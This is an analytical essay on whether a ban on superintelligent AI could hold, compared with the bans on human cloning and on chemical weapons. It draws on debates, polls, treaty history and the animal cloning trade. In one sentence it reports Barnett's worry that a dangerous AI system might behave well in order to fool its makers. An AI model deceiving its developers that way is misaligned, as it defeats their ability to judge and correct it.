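# Moral revulsion, popular demand and the prospects for banning AI

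## Why is AI said to be harder to ban than cloning or chemical weapons?

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies want to build it, and a growing number of politicians and campaigners want governments to ban it. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills to ban it in the United States and the United Kingdom.

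When people doubt that a society can give up a powerful technology at all, advocates of an AI ban usually answer with precedents. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024) lists human cloning, heritable changes to human genes, eugenics and advanced bioweapons among the things that humanity chose not to develop or stopped developing. The companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as models for checking that countries comply (*Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*).

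Sceptics reply that cloning and poison gas are the wrong precedents, because people recoiled from both and hardly anyone wanted to buy either. They say vast numbers of people use AI and few find it disgusting. *People Are Morally Against Cloning* (Ascott and Miller, 2026) draws a similar contrast between human cloning, which Americans still tell the pollster Gallup is among the least morally acceptable practices, and AI trained on what companies' employees know and do, which those companies are racing to build.

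A norm is a shared expectation about what actors ought to do, backed by approval and disapproval, with or without a law. A taboo is a norm so strong that people treat breaking it as unthinkable, without weighing the advantages and disadvantages. Stigma is the social disgrace attached to a product, a practice, or the people who make or use it. Visceral revulsion is disgust or horror that people feel before any argument about effects. Opposition to cloning seems to be partly visceral. The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action*, which argues against cloning children, grants that the deeper sources of Americans' opposition can be hard to articulate and defend. Popular demand is ordinary people's wish to have and use a product. It is distinct from demand from firms, armies and states, though people in the dispute often conflate the two.

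Reproductive cloning creates a child or animal that is nearly genetically identical to an existing individual. Scottish researchers cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996. Within a few years, more than thirty countries had outlawed human reproductive cloning, according to Takala and Häyry (2025), in *Pure Cloning*, though no treaty bans it worldwide. Nobody has reliably reported the birth of a human clone.

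Chemical weapons are toxic substances meant to kill or disable people by poisoning, and the devices that deliver them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its member states to use, develop, produce or stockpile them, and requires members to destroy any they hold. It also provides for inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only one other major non-nuclear arms agreement since the Second World War with verification requirements, and the parties to that agreement have abandoned it.

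### The exchange of 2023

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded an automation company, stated the sceptical view unusually explicitly in the comments beneath his essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). In the essay itself, he put the chance that society would hold back advanced AI by law for more than ten years at between 10% and 50%, and named a public fear like the fear of human cloning as one way this could happen. He thought a long ban would do harm, and that maintaining it would probably require a global police state, because computing keeps getting cheaper and any country that broke the ban could become enormously rich.

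Greg Colbourn, a commenter who wanted an indefinite pause, replied that a taboo could take the place of policing. He argued that few people would want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI able to do nearly all human intellectual work) if the world accepted that it would lead to extinction by default. He asked how many human clones had been born in a world without a police state. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* similarly argues that existing institutions have already produced long pauses in other technologies.

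Barnett thought a very long taboo on AI was possible but improbable. Well-funded companies were already trying hard to build AGI, and he doubted that such companies had ever tried hard to clone humans. He expected the benefits of AGI to be larger and to come sooner. Cloning one human might cost tens of millions of dollars, whereas he expected that training an AGI would eventually cost about one million, after which anyone with the file could copy it. The chips that train AI also run video games, so a taboo would have to cover many things that people consider harmless. AGI was "just software", and he did not think many people felt disgust at GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. He also expected that people would never fully agree on the danger, because the arguments were speculative and a dangerous system might behave well to fool its makers.

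Colbourn replied to several of these points. He noted that polite society had liked eugenics until the Nazis came along, so an idea with respectable backers can still become unacceptable. He argued that a ban need only cover huge concentrations of chips, at least at first, and that ordinary consumers would not notice it for a long time. He said disgust might arrive once AI models controlled robots that could do people's jobs, which he thought could be a year or two away. He largely agreed with Barnett on consensus, and wrote that asking for a ban before any disaster was like asking for a global lockdown in December 2019, before large numbers of people had died.

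Neither man cited a survey on disgust, so their exchange is not evidence of how people feel about AI. But Barnett's case depended little on feelings, since only one of his six reasons concerns disgust and most of the others are about money, cost and hardware. In the same discussion, he listed reasons people might still come to fear AI, including job loss, the strangeness of the systems, and conservative worries about traditional values.

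He was listing them for a harsher sceptic, who put the chance of a worldwide pause at zero. The sceptic counted ten powers able to build AGI, gave each a 20% chance of agreeing to stop, and multiplied these to get about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰). The multiplication assumes that each government decides independently, and another participant objected that they would all be looking at the same facts. The sceptic accepted that the decisions were linked but insisted that each government would still need its own reasons to stop. The sceptic also wrote that humans are tool users and will not leave a powerful tool idle after seventy years of work on it, except for a tool that they expect to blow up every time, like an antimatter bomb. That is a large exception, because Colbourn believed AGI was such a tool.

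### From disgust to competitive advantage

Two years later, Barnett argued the case on different grounds. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) does not mention disgust or taboo. The three run Mechanize, a company that sells automation, and their essay closes by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Their commercial stake in the idea that nobody can stop automation is a reason to check the argument closely, but not to dismiss it.

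Barnett and colleagues claim that people discover technologies more than they choose them. Inventors working apart often reach the same result at nearly the same time, as two men did in 1886 with the method still used to smelt aluminium, and civilisations with no contact have developed similar tools and institutions. From this, Barnett and colleagues infer that physical constraints and economic incentives largely determine what people build. They argue that the United States could hold back nuclear power, an apparent exception, because coal, oil and gas do the same job for nearly the same price. The real test, in their view, is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to limit them.

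Human cloning is harder for them to explain, and they acknowledge that it "appears to be a genuine counterexample". They answer that cloning would need many decades, perhaps centuries, to give anyone a meaningful competitive advantage, and that only about one human generation has passed since it became feasible. Restraint so far is therefore little evidence of how governments would treat technologies with immediate benefits. They conclude that when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, governments may delay or regulate it but cannot forgo it.

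This is a better argument than the one from disgust because it names a mechanism, but it is hard to test. If every technology that people have left alone counts as one whose advantages have yet to arrive, no case of restraint could count against the theory, at least not within a lifetime. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) gives an example that the theory has trouble explaining. She thinks the genetic modification of humans would make countries more competitive, yet they have barely pursued it, even without an explicit agreement. Her guess is that economic forces are weaker than people usually think. She is less sure about chemical weapons, which she lists as "maybe chemical weapons", noting that perhaps they simply aren't useful. Although she advocates slowing AI, this is the same explanation that sceptics give.

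Grace also questions whether dangerous AI offers an advantage to anyone. If a superintelligence would probably destroy its makers along with everyone else, they gain nothing by building one, however much money seems to be at stake, though they might still build it by mistake. Much of the disagreement about competitive pressure is therefore about risk, and about whether the people in charge would see it in time.

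A more formal version of the argument from advantage comes from *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which treats AI as a coordination failure, a situation where each actor gains by pressing ahead although all would do better if all held back. The paper scores such situations on five conditions: the number of independent actors, the harm that one actor's choice does to others, the strength of the incentive to press ahead, the size of the collective loss, and the difficulty of enforcement. Each score *I* runs from 10 for low to 10,000 for extreme, and the index is the fifth root of their product:

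ι = (*I*₁ × *I*₂ × *I*₃ × *I*₄ × *I*₅)^(1/5)

Transformative AI scores 1,000 on the first two conditions and 10,000 on the other three, for an overall score of about 3,981, compared with 1,000 for nuclear security. Public revulsion is not one of the five conditions. The scores are judgements, and the paper describes the tenfold step between levels as somewhat arbitrary, so the gap reflects opinion more than measurement. For today's competition in AI, as distinct from a race to superintelligence, the paper suggests a score of roughly 1,000, the same as climate change. The paper doesn't score chemical weapons, but it contrasts their limited strategic value with the extreme military and economic value of AI.

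### The argument set out

The popular form of the sceptical reply can be written as follows.

1. Most people find reproductive cloning and chemical weapons revolting.
2. Few ordinary people ever wanted either of them.
3. The bans on them held because of this revulsion and this weak demand.
4. AI arouses little revulsion, and ordinary people want it and use it in vast numbers.
5. A ban on AI would therefore lack what made the earlier bans hold.

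Conclusion: a ban on AI, including a ban on superintelligence, would not hold.

In premise 4 "AI" means chatbots and similar products, which people already use, but in the conclusion it also includes superintelligence, which nobody can yet buy. Advocates of a ban rely heavily on this difference. Aguirre thinks that humanity could get nearly all the benefits it wants from systems below a fixed limit on computing power. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, concedes that people associate AI with benign tools like ChatGPT, "at least for now", but adds that a ban could leave ChatGPT running. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, one of the supporters quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, wants AI tools that help cure diseases and says most people do not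 want the rest of what the companies are selling. Barnett's point about shared chips is the natural reply, since products and prohibited research may be much harder to tell apart in a data centre than on paper.

The other word is "demand". Premise 2 is true of chemical weapons, but only trivially, because ordinary people do not buy artillery shells of any kind. The buyers who mattered were armies. If "demand" is to explain why the gas ban held, it has to include demand from armies, and the comparison with AI then depends on how much AI is worth to states and firms. The number of people who enjoy a chatbot would matter only so far as it adds to that worth or makes voters resist a ban.

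### Three readings of "because"

Premise 3 is also ambiguous, and how much the argument proves depends on what "because" means there.

It could mean that no ban holds without both revulsion and weak demand. The conclusion requires a claim nearly this strong. A single lasting ban on a product that many people wanted, or on one that disgusted nobody, would refute the claim that both are necessary. A sceptic can instead claim only that a ban needs at least one of the two conditions. AI has neither, by premise 4, so the argument still works. Refuting this weaker claim would take a lasting ban on something that people wanted and that did not disgust them. If revulsion at a practice developed only after governments had banned it, then revulsion was not needed to start the ban, though it might have helped to keep it in place.

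The claim may instead be that revulsion and weak popular demand are enough for a ban to hold, but nuclear weapons look like a counterexample. They horrify people and no ordinary person wants to buy one, yet nine states have them. A sceptic could reply that demand from states should count, but that would mean giving up popular demand as the explanation. Even if the claim were true, it would not show that a ban on AI would fail, because a ban could still hold without those two conditions, just as a street can be wet when it has not rained.

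On the most modest reading, revulsion and weak demand only made the bans easier. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) comes close to this in its account of when arms control works. One of its conditions is that a weapon's perceived horribleness outweighs its military value, so the more useful a weapon is, the more horrible it must seem for a ban to last. Other conditions include that states can check on one another and that only a few states need to agree. The paper judged that broad bans on AI were unlikely to succeed because AI has so many uses, which leaves open whether a narrower ban could.

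Refuting the modest reading would take a comparison across many products, showing that bans on wanted and inoffensive things last about as long as bans on unwanted and revolting ones. A fair comparison is difficult because things that are both unwanted and revolting seldom need a ban, and because people remember the bans that held. If the reading is correct, AI is harder to ban than cloning by some unknown amount, and other conditions might make up the difference. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) relies on such conditions. Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, takes nuclear weapons as the model and does not mention disgust. The case rests on supply: one Taiwanese company makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, one Dutch company builds the machines needed to make them, and satellites can see the data centres. Miotti also warns that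 within a few years the necessary hardware could shrink until nobody can monitor it.

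## Was human cloning stopped by revulsion or by lack of demand?

Governments began outlawing human cloning long before anyone could do it. To make Dolly, scientists removed the nucleus, which holds nearly all the DNA, from a sheep's egg, fused the egg with a cell from another sheep's udder, and placed the embryo in a womb. News of the lamb broke on 23 February 1997. Within weeks President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for research on cloning people, although Kass (1998) noted in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* that the government was not funding any.

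Clinton also asked a national bioethics commission for advice. In June 1997 its members called attempts to clone a person morally unacceptable "at this time" and recommended a federal ban lasting three to five years. A time limit makes sense if the main objection is danger, since research might make cloning safer, but not if the objection is that cloning is wrong in itself.

### A patchwork of laws

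The United States still has no federal statute against reproductive cloning. The House of Representatives passed bills in 2001 and 2003 that would have banned cloning embryos for research as well as cloning babies, but both died in the Senate. In *Preventing a Brave New World*, Kass had urged Congress to include embryos because he thought that once laboratories were making them, the best chance of preventing cloned children would be gone. Some legislators wanted a narrower law because they hoped that cells from cloned embryos would cure diseases. About fifteen states have their own laws, starting with California in 1997. Some forbid all human cloning, while others forbid only the birth of a cloned child.

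In January 1998 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that includes most European states, opened for signature a protocol that forbids creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. It binds only the states that ratify it. France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning at the United Nations in 2001, and hardly any government defended the practice. The talks failed over whether the treaty should also ban cloning embryos for research, as the United States and its allies wanted. In 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Britain and China, which allowed the research, voted against it.

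A hoax had hardened positions on cloning. In December 2002, Clonaid, a company founded by a religious group that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. Its director showed no baby, picture or test results. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan (2003), in *What If Anything Is Wrong with Cloning a Human Being*, blamed the announcement for Germany's move a month later towards a ban on all cloned embryos.

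So nearly every government disapproved of cloned babies, and they still could not agree on a treaty, because some of them wanted the research.

### Kass on the wisdom of repugnance

Leon Kass, a physician and biochemist who later chaired George W. Bush's bioethics council, made the best-known case for trusting disgust at cloning. He thought that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that people cannot fully put into words. But he granted that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them.

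Kass's main example was incest between father and daughter, even when both consent. People can point to the genetic risk for any children, but that risk does not explain the horror, and nobody thinks the horror is suspect because it lacks a complete justification. Kass put human cloning in the same class. He concluded that widespread horror is initial evidence that something is wrong, and that those who want to dismiss it bear the burden of proof.

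Kass also gave more ordinary reasons for opposing cloning. He argued that the first attempts would be experiments on a child who could not consent, that the child would grow up being compared with the person copied, and that parents would be making children to a design instead of accepting whatever child came.

The main objection is that disgust has been a poor guide in the past. Writing for Econlib in 2009, the economist Bryan Caplan listed vaccination, dissection, caesarean sections and interracial marriage among the things that once repelled people and should not have. He proposed discounting disgust when the thing is unfamiliar, when it involves bodily fluids or the body's inner workings, when other people encourage the reaction, and when people easily get used to the thing. He thought human cloning met all four conditions.

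Several of his readers disagreed. One pointed out that disgust can also grow with knowledge, as it does when people learn about industrial slaughterhouses. Another accused him of confusing squeamishness with conscience, and a third replied that many people had felt moral revulsion at mixed-race marriages too. That reply is hard for Kass to answer, because he needs a way to identify the crucial cases without relying on disgust, and his ordinary arguments would have to supply it.

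Kass feared that disgust at human cloning would fade, which was partly why he wanted a law against it. He complained that films and jokes had weakened people's resistance, and that the press had greeted Dolly with puns about sheep. Bryan Caplan also expected people to get used to clones quickly, but he welcomed this.

### What Americans think, and what they feel

So far, public opinion has hardly softened. Gallup has asked Americans in most years since 2001 whether cloning is morally acceptable.

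| Year | Cloning humans acceptable | Cloning animals acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 7% | 31% |
| 2018 | 16% | 40% |
| 2025 | 8% | 34% |
| 2026 | 9% | 27% |

Acceptance of both animal and human cloning peaked in May 2018, four months after Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. It has since fallen, although Gallup suggested at the time that Americans' growing liberalism on other moral questions might be spreading to cloning. In 2026 acceptance of animal cloning was the lowest on record, and Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reported similarly low acceptance of both kinds among Democrats, Republicans and independents. The margin of error is about four points in a typical year, so the rise from 8% to 9% for human cloning is too small to be meaningful, but the fall from 16% is probably real.

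In January 2003, 86% of Americans told Gallup that cloning intended to produce a birth should be illegal. But opinion varied a good deal with the purpose of the cloning. In another poll, 90% opposed cloning designed to produce a human being, while 59% favoured cloning human organs for transplants.

Gallup asked about moral judgement, though, and a person can judge something wrong without feeling disgust. In *Emotional Reactions to Human Reproductive Cloning* (2016), the philosopher Joshua May tested Kass's claim about feelings directly. He gave 226 Americans, recruited online, a short explanation of cloning and asked which emotions came to mind. Only 11.5% used "disgust" or a similar word. When he then showed them a list of emotions, 31% picked disgust or repugnance, 45% picked anxiety, and 68% picked interest or curiosity. Among the 107 who thought cloning immoral, 59% picked disgust.

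May's sample was unusually tolerant. Only 47% called cloning immoral, against more than 80% in Gallup's polls of those years. May thinks the explanation he gave participants, which mentioned infertile couples, dispelled some myths. He also let people choose a midpoint, which Gallup did not. A representative sample might therefore show more disgust, and people may also have felt more of it in 1997, when nobody measured it. But some of those who picked "disgust" may have meant only that they disapproved. In a companion paper, *Repugnance as Performance Error* (2016), May argued that disgust has little influence on moral judgements about such matters.

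The sceptical argument's first premise, that most people find reproductive cloning revolting, is weaker than it sounds. Most Americans condemn cloning, but the only direct measurement of disgust found it in a minority. Gallup's series also doesn't show how much of the condemnation is consequence-insensitive, meaning that people would still condemn cloning even if it proved safe and beneficial.

### Cloned pets, horses and cattle

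Most Americans also consider cloning animals morally wrong (64% in 2026), but companies sell it openly. Viagen, a Texas firm, charges about $50,000 for a dog or cat and $85,000 for a horse, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas Decacorn Colossal Buys Viagen, a Texas Pioneer in Animal Cloning*. IFLScience's *So You've Decided To Clone Your Pet For $50,000* (September 2026) reports the same price for pets.

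Exact numbers of cloned animals are hard to establish. Viagen's president, Blake Russell, said in Youth Time's *Want To Have Your Pet Living Forever* that the figures were confidential, but that the firm had produced several hundred horses, and cattle and pigs "well into the thousands". *Pet cloning where we are today*, in the veterinary magazine dvm360, put the number of cloned dogs worldwide at a few hundred, with a waiting list of about two months. The business doubled between 2017 and 2022, according to The Debrief's *Colossal Biosciences Advances Its De-Extinction Efforts with Acquisition of Cloning Company Viagen*.

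The United States barely regulates pet cloning. Companies need no federal or state licence and do not have to record how many animals they use, according to Scientific American's *The Hidden Dogs of Dog Cloning*, which cites a book on the industry. Britain and the European Union restrict the production of clones, but their residents still buy them. Particle.news' *Pet Cloning Returns to Focus as Colossal Buys Viagen* describes a British firm that stores tissue in Britain and has partners in the United States do the cloning. The firm has had about 50 customers so far.

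The industry is still looking for new buyers. Rao (2026), in *Give a dog a clone*, reported on Warhound, a startup that plans to genetically modify dogs and clone them for military and other missions. In July 2026 a Chinese team announced a dog-cloning method that should lower costs, according to China Daily's *Dog-cloning innovation cheaper, more efficient* (2026).

A practice that almost two-thirds of a country calls wrong can still be legal and growing, partly because a market needs only a minority to buy. An older Gallup question found 82% of Americans against cloning pets and 15% in favour, but 15% of Americans is tens of millions of people. Dog owners are keener. Kinship's *74% of Gen Z Says They'd Pay to Clone Their Dog* cites a survey of 1,900 of them in which half said they would clone their dog if they could. That is a stated preference (what people say they want) rather than a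 revealed preference (what their choices suggest they want), and at $50,000 a dog, very few have actually done it.

Outside biotechnology, moral disapproval hasn't stopped people from having extramarital affairs either. Affairs and human cloning have usually been at the bottom of Gallup's moral acceptability list since it began.

The comparison has limits, because fewer Americans condemn animal cloning than human cloning, and they probably condemn it less strongly. The veterinary article *Is cloning horses ethical* describes public repugnance at cloned animals as real but poorly defined. People also tolerate failed pregnancies and deformed newborns in cattle that they would never tolerate in humans. Still, the animal cloning trade is good evidence that widespread moral disapproval alone does not stop a legal product that some people want.

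### The market that WIRED expected

Human cloning had its own confident enthusiasts. Dave Karpf went through back issues of the technology magazine WIRED and found that between 1997 and 2002 it repeatedly presented human cloning as inevitable. In June 1997 Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that fear of clones was a form of racism. The March 1998 cover showed a fictional cloned girl. In the same issue the physicist Richard Seed, who had announced that he would clone a human, wrote that if he did not, someone else would.

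The boldest forecast, on a magazine cover in February 2001, was that a human would be cloned within twelve months. Brian Alexander, who wrote the story, had met would-be cloners and a rich father who wanted to clone his dead son, and he saw an industry forming to serve "a market that doesn't quite exist yet". The head of one animal-cloning company told him that somebody had surely cloned a human already, because it was "too bloody easy". The company closed after losing a patent dispute in 2003.

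Scientists mostly saw no market for human cloning and no purpose in it. "No one's really suggested any good reason for doing it," said Robin Lovell-Badge, a developmental biologist in London, quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Will 'common sense' keep us from making human clones*. A clone of a dead child would be a different person, and he thought creating one would be more traumatic for everyone. Arthur Caplan predicted in 2003 that cloning would be a sideshow of human reproduction, because people lose interest once they understand what it cannot do.

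Better substitutes for cloning also became available. The New Atlantis pointed out that couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can use donor sperm or eggs, or have their embryos tested. Starting in 2006, researchers learned to turn ordinary adult cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, which removed the main medical reason for cloning embryos. The Stanford law professor Hank Greely said in Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet* that this made the earlier embryo-cloning research irrelevant. He added that cloning may have lost its glamour to gene editing.

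Pet cloning is evidence against the idea that people stopped wanting human clones once they understood that a clone is not the original. Hundreds of owners have paid to clone a pet, even though the clone is not the animal they lost, and some grieving parents might well pay to clone a child. Greely (2020) noted in *Human reproductive cloning* that such parents still exist, that egocentric billionaires have grown in number, and that many countries have never banned cloning. He could not explain why nobody even announces a plan to clone a person any more.

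### Why there is not even one

Weak demand explains why there is no human cloning industry, but it does not fully resolve Greely's puzzle, because one rich client and one willing laboratory would be enough for a first clone.

For the first sixteen years, human cloning was stopped mostly by technical difficulty, so nobody's restraint was really tested. Dolly's makers transferred 277 nuclei, implanted 29 embryos and got one lamb. Human cells proved harder. Cloned human embryos stopped dividing after a few rounds, and a South Korean team that reported success in 2004 had fabricated its results. A group in Oregon finally cloned human embryos in 2013, after earlier work that used more than 15,000 monkey eggs. Until then, Clonaid and the two fertility doctors who had promised a clone by the early 2000s could not have produced one.

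After 2013 the obstacle to human cloning was its danger. The New Atlantis reported that, as of 2010, only 1% to 3% of cloned animal embryos placed in females led to live births, and that in half of the cattle studies it cited, at least 44% of the clones had defects. The biologist Robert Lanza told Scientific American that cloning a human would be like putting a baby in a rocket with an even chance of blowing up. According to Greely, the 2018 monkey cloning took about 80 embryos and six pregnancies to produce two live births. To repeat that in women, a cloner would need many egg donors and surrogate mothers, and doctors to manage the miscarriages. Arthur Caplan doubted that anyone could keep such a project secret.

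Scientists with the skill to clone a person also had careers to lose. Karpf argues that WIRED's picture of a rogue genius ignored how laboratories work. A university team that cloned a child in secret would have to lie to its ethics board for years, and everyone on it would lose their job if caught. He also stresses the lack of money, since governments had declined to fund the work and private investors rarely pay for basic research whose outcome nobody can estimate. The threat to careers did little to deter Clonaid, which had no reputation to protect, but Clonaid also lacked the skill.

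Gene editing shows that such penalties can fail. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two babies whose embryos he had edited, although most of his profession considered this unacceptable. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison. His technique worked in embryos, and he believed it offered a medical benefit. Someone trying to clone a human today would have a less reliable technique and a much weaker claim to be helping anyone.

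Revulsion probably made the laws quicker to pass and the professional penalties harsher, and it may have kept the technique from improving by discouraging public funding. But the danger of cloning would have justified much of this without any disgust. When the fertility doctor Panayiotis Zavos claimed to have implanted cloned embryos, a Professor Surani accused him of breaking a "universally-accepted ban", and said that scientists had agreed to it because most cloned animal embryos are abnormal (quoted in First Things' *Sound and "Ethical" Fury Against Human Cloning Signifying Nothing*). Many countries had no such ban in law, so Surani was describing a norm among scientists, which he justified on grounds of safety.

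Animal cloning also suggests that whether people clone depends largely on the benefits. In 2003, people had been trying desperately to clone dogs, as Arthur Caplan put it, and failing. They kept trying because it could make money, and a South Korean team succeeded two years later. In polo, a good horse wins matches within a few years. *Deja ewe or eww* (2025) repeats a report that the top-ranked player, Adolfo Cambiaso, has more than 100 clones of his best horses. This fits the claim by Barnett and his Mechanize colleagues that people forgo cloning only where its advantages are slow to arrive.

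The third premise of the sceptical argument, that revulsion and weak demand made the ban hold, therefore needs correcting. Weak demand did matter, but so did the danger to the very child the customer wanted, which was plain from every animal experiment. Together, they left the ban on human cloning with little to prevent. Nobody knows whether it would hold if cloning a child became about as safe as IVF.

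## How did chemical weapons become taboo?

Poison gas is a harder test of restraint than human cloning because it worked. German troops released chlorine near the Belgian town of Ypres on 22 April 1915, and both sides used gas for the rest of the First World War. Since then, armies with large stocks of gas have seldom used it, even when their generals wanted to.

Two political scientists disagree about where this restraint came from. Cole (1998), in *The Poison Weapons Taboo*, argues that people have loathed poison since ancient times and that the loathing may be partly biological. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, argues that politics and luck produced the taboo over little more than a century. AI may not provoke the revulsion that Cole thinks gas met from the start, but if Price is right, a society can acquire a taboo that it did not begin with.

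### An old horror of poison

Cole's first evidence is how long people have condemned poisoned weapons. The Hindu Laws of Manu, written more than two thousand years ago, forbade warriors to use weapons smeared with poison. Greek and Roman writers called such weapons abominable. In the twelfth century the English monk William of Malmesbury wrote that a man who killed with poisoned arrows owed his success to luck rather than courage.

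Cole also looked at societies without modern technology. The Ainu of Japan and the !Kung of southern Africa hunted animals with poisoned arrows but did not shoot them at people, although the poison would presumably have worked just as well. An encyclopedia covering about 1,000 such societies listed seven under curare, a paralysing plant poison, and mentioned its use only for hunting. Cole suggests that people hesitated to fight with substances that also served as medicine and magic because they feared that misusing them might anger the spirits.

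Cole based the biological part on experiments on fear. Researchers gave people electric shocks while showing them slides, then showed the same slides without shocks. People stayed afraid of snakes and spiders, but not of houses, flowers, guns or electric sockets. Guns and sockets are dangerous, but too recent to have shaped human evolution. In another experiment, laboratory-bred monkeys watched videos of frightened monkeys and learned to fear a toy snake but not a toy rabbit. Cole infers that humans may inherit a readiness to fear venomous animals, and perhaps poison in general.

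Price rejects the idea that genes explain the aversion to gas, asking why people would then have no genetic aversion to cutting steel, napalm and bullets. Cole answers with the slide experiments, in which pictures of snakes produced a lasting fear and pictures of guns did not.

That answer is incomplete. The experiments measured fear of being harmed, but an army has an obvious reason to want a weapon that terrifies the enemy. The evidence from tribal societies is mostly a lack of reports that they used poison in war. The encyclopedia's curare list left out the Yanomami of South America, who put it on their arrows for war as well as hunting, so the list could have missed others. Cole also grants that anthropologists have not linked restraint to repugnance, and that some think tribes used poison to make their enemies suffer more. He calls the case for an innate repugnance "only suggestive".

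The ancient condemnations are better evidence, and Price's research partly supports them. According to the notes in Price's *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995), governments meeting at The Hague in 1899 agreed to ban poison in war without any real discussion. The British had also rejected a proposal to use choking smoke during the Crimean War of the 1850s, because they thought no honourable combatant could use it. But an old rule can have a political origin too. Price thinks rulers wanted to exclude poison from their struggles for power because they could not defend against it. He cites a study that traces the rule to medieval monarchs, whose rivals often poisoned their food or drink.

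### A ban on shells that nobody had

Price calls his method genealogy, a term he takes from the philosophers Friedrich Nietzsche and Michel Foucault. A genealogist traces how accidents and struggles for power gave a moral rule its present meaning, rather than looking for a single origin.

Price's account of gas starts with a separate agreement at the same Hague conference, in which most of the major powers promised not to use projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The promise covered only wars among the countries that made it, and it lapsed if any other country joined the fighting. In an interview for BackStory's *The Thin Red Line*, Price called the ban "almost a throwaway", because no army had such shells and giving them up required no sacrifice.

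Stanley Fair, a lieutenant colonel in the US Army's Chemical Corps, explained the vote differently in *What's Wrong With Gas Warfare?* (Fair, 1966). He wrote that most delegates thought certain weapons were intrinsically immoral and believed that suffocation was a worse death than being shot. Both accounts could be true, since delegates could dislike the idea of gas and also think they would lose little by banning it. The United States refused to join because it doubted that such a promise would restrain a country at war. One US delegate noticed that others were already attaching "odium" to this position.

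The 1899 Hague ban on gas shells is an encouraging precedent for people who want to prohibit superintelligence before anyone builds it, because nobody had built gas shells either. But no industry was spending heavily to make them at the time, and the ban failed to prevent gas warfare in the First World War.

### Gas in the trenches

At Ypres the Germans released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it. They argued that this was legal because they had fired no projectiles, and that the French had used tear-gas grenades first. British newspapers called the attack savage and diabolical. But the French had been working on their own war gas, and the British general Charles Ferguson, who thought gas was cowardly, concluded that Britain had to copy the Germans. By the end of the war, according to one estimate that BackStory repeats, 40% of artillery shells contained chemicals.

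The armies refrained from deliberately using gas on civilians. Cole treats this as a sign that the taboo still had some force, while Price thinks fear of retaliation mattered as much as morals.

People soon defended gas as cheap and even humane. *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons* (Mattox, 2020) quotes the inventor of a British gas weapon, who calculated that mass production would cut the cost of killing Germans to sixteen shillings each. The First World War produced about 1.29 million gas casualties. About 93% survived, although 12% were permanently disabled. A 1928 US Army study found that American soldiers wounded by gas were twelve times as likely to live as those wounded by other weapons. The military writer B.H. Liddell Hart, who had survived a gas attack, recommended gas for future wars as more humane than high explosive. In 1926 the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, called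 it "one of the most humane weapons of warfare".

Gas horrified some soldiers. Ernest Shepard, a British sergeant major, wrote that his men had "died like rats in a trap", and that his regiment would take no more prisoners. Price argues that such horror was common but far from universal, and that many soldiers came to accept gas as they got used to it and to their masks. He cites *All Quiet on the Western Front*, Erich Maria Remarque's novel of trench life, in which tanks frighten the soldiers most. Fair quotes the novel's hospital scene, where gas patients cough up their burnt lungs. The novel can be used to support either view, so it is weak evidence for both.

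Fair thought that gas magnified an innate fear of suffocation, which is a simpler biological explanation than Cole's explanation about snakes. But he mostly blamed Allied propaganda about Ypres and later sensational journalism, which he thought had conditioned the public to feel revulsion at the words "gas warfare", much as Pavlov conditioned his dogs. Fair was proposing a publicity campaign to make gas acceptable, so he had a reason to describe the revulsion as something that better information could undo. Price had no such aim, but he also concluded that the politics around gas mattered more than its physical effects.

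### The lobby that frightened its own public

After the war, some of the alarm about gas came from the Chemical Warfare Service, the American army's gas branch. In March 1921 the *New York Times*, drawing on accounts the Service had circulated, reported that three drops of a new poison would kill anyone they touched. Such publicity made gas sound important, but it also gave people a reason to ban it. Few civilians had experienced gas, which Price thinks made them more afraid of gas bombs falling on cities.

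The American government pushed for a ban at conferences in Washington in 1921–22 and Geneva in 1925, although it recognised that it would be giving up a material advantage. The resulting Geneva Protocol banned using poison gas and germ weapons in war, but not owning them. Most countries reserved the right to use gas against anyone who broke the agreement.

When the Protocol reached the US Senate in 1926, the Chemical Warfare Service changed its message, and its officers gave reassuring accounts of gas. The president of the American Chemical Society blamed public feeling on hysteria and propaganda. Senator Wadsworth, who led the opposition to the Protocol, cited army casualty figures to argue that gas was the least cruel weapon. He also had telegrams of support from the American Legion, the Veterans of Foreign Wars and the Association of Military Surgeons. Senator Heflin, who supported the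 Protocol, complained about witnesses who testified "how delightful gas is". The opponents won, and the United States did not join the Protocol until 1975.

Gas had organised support from an army branch, a scientific profession and veterans who had faced it. These supporters kept the United States out of the treaty for half a century, but every peacetime president from Harding to Franklin Roosevelt promised to observe it.

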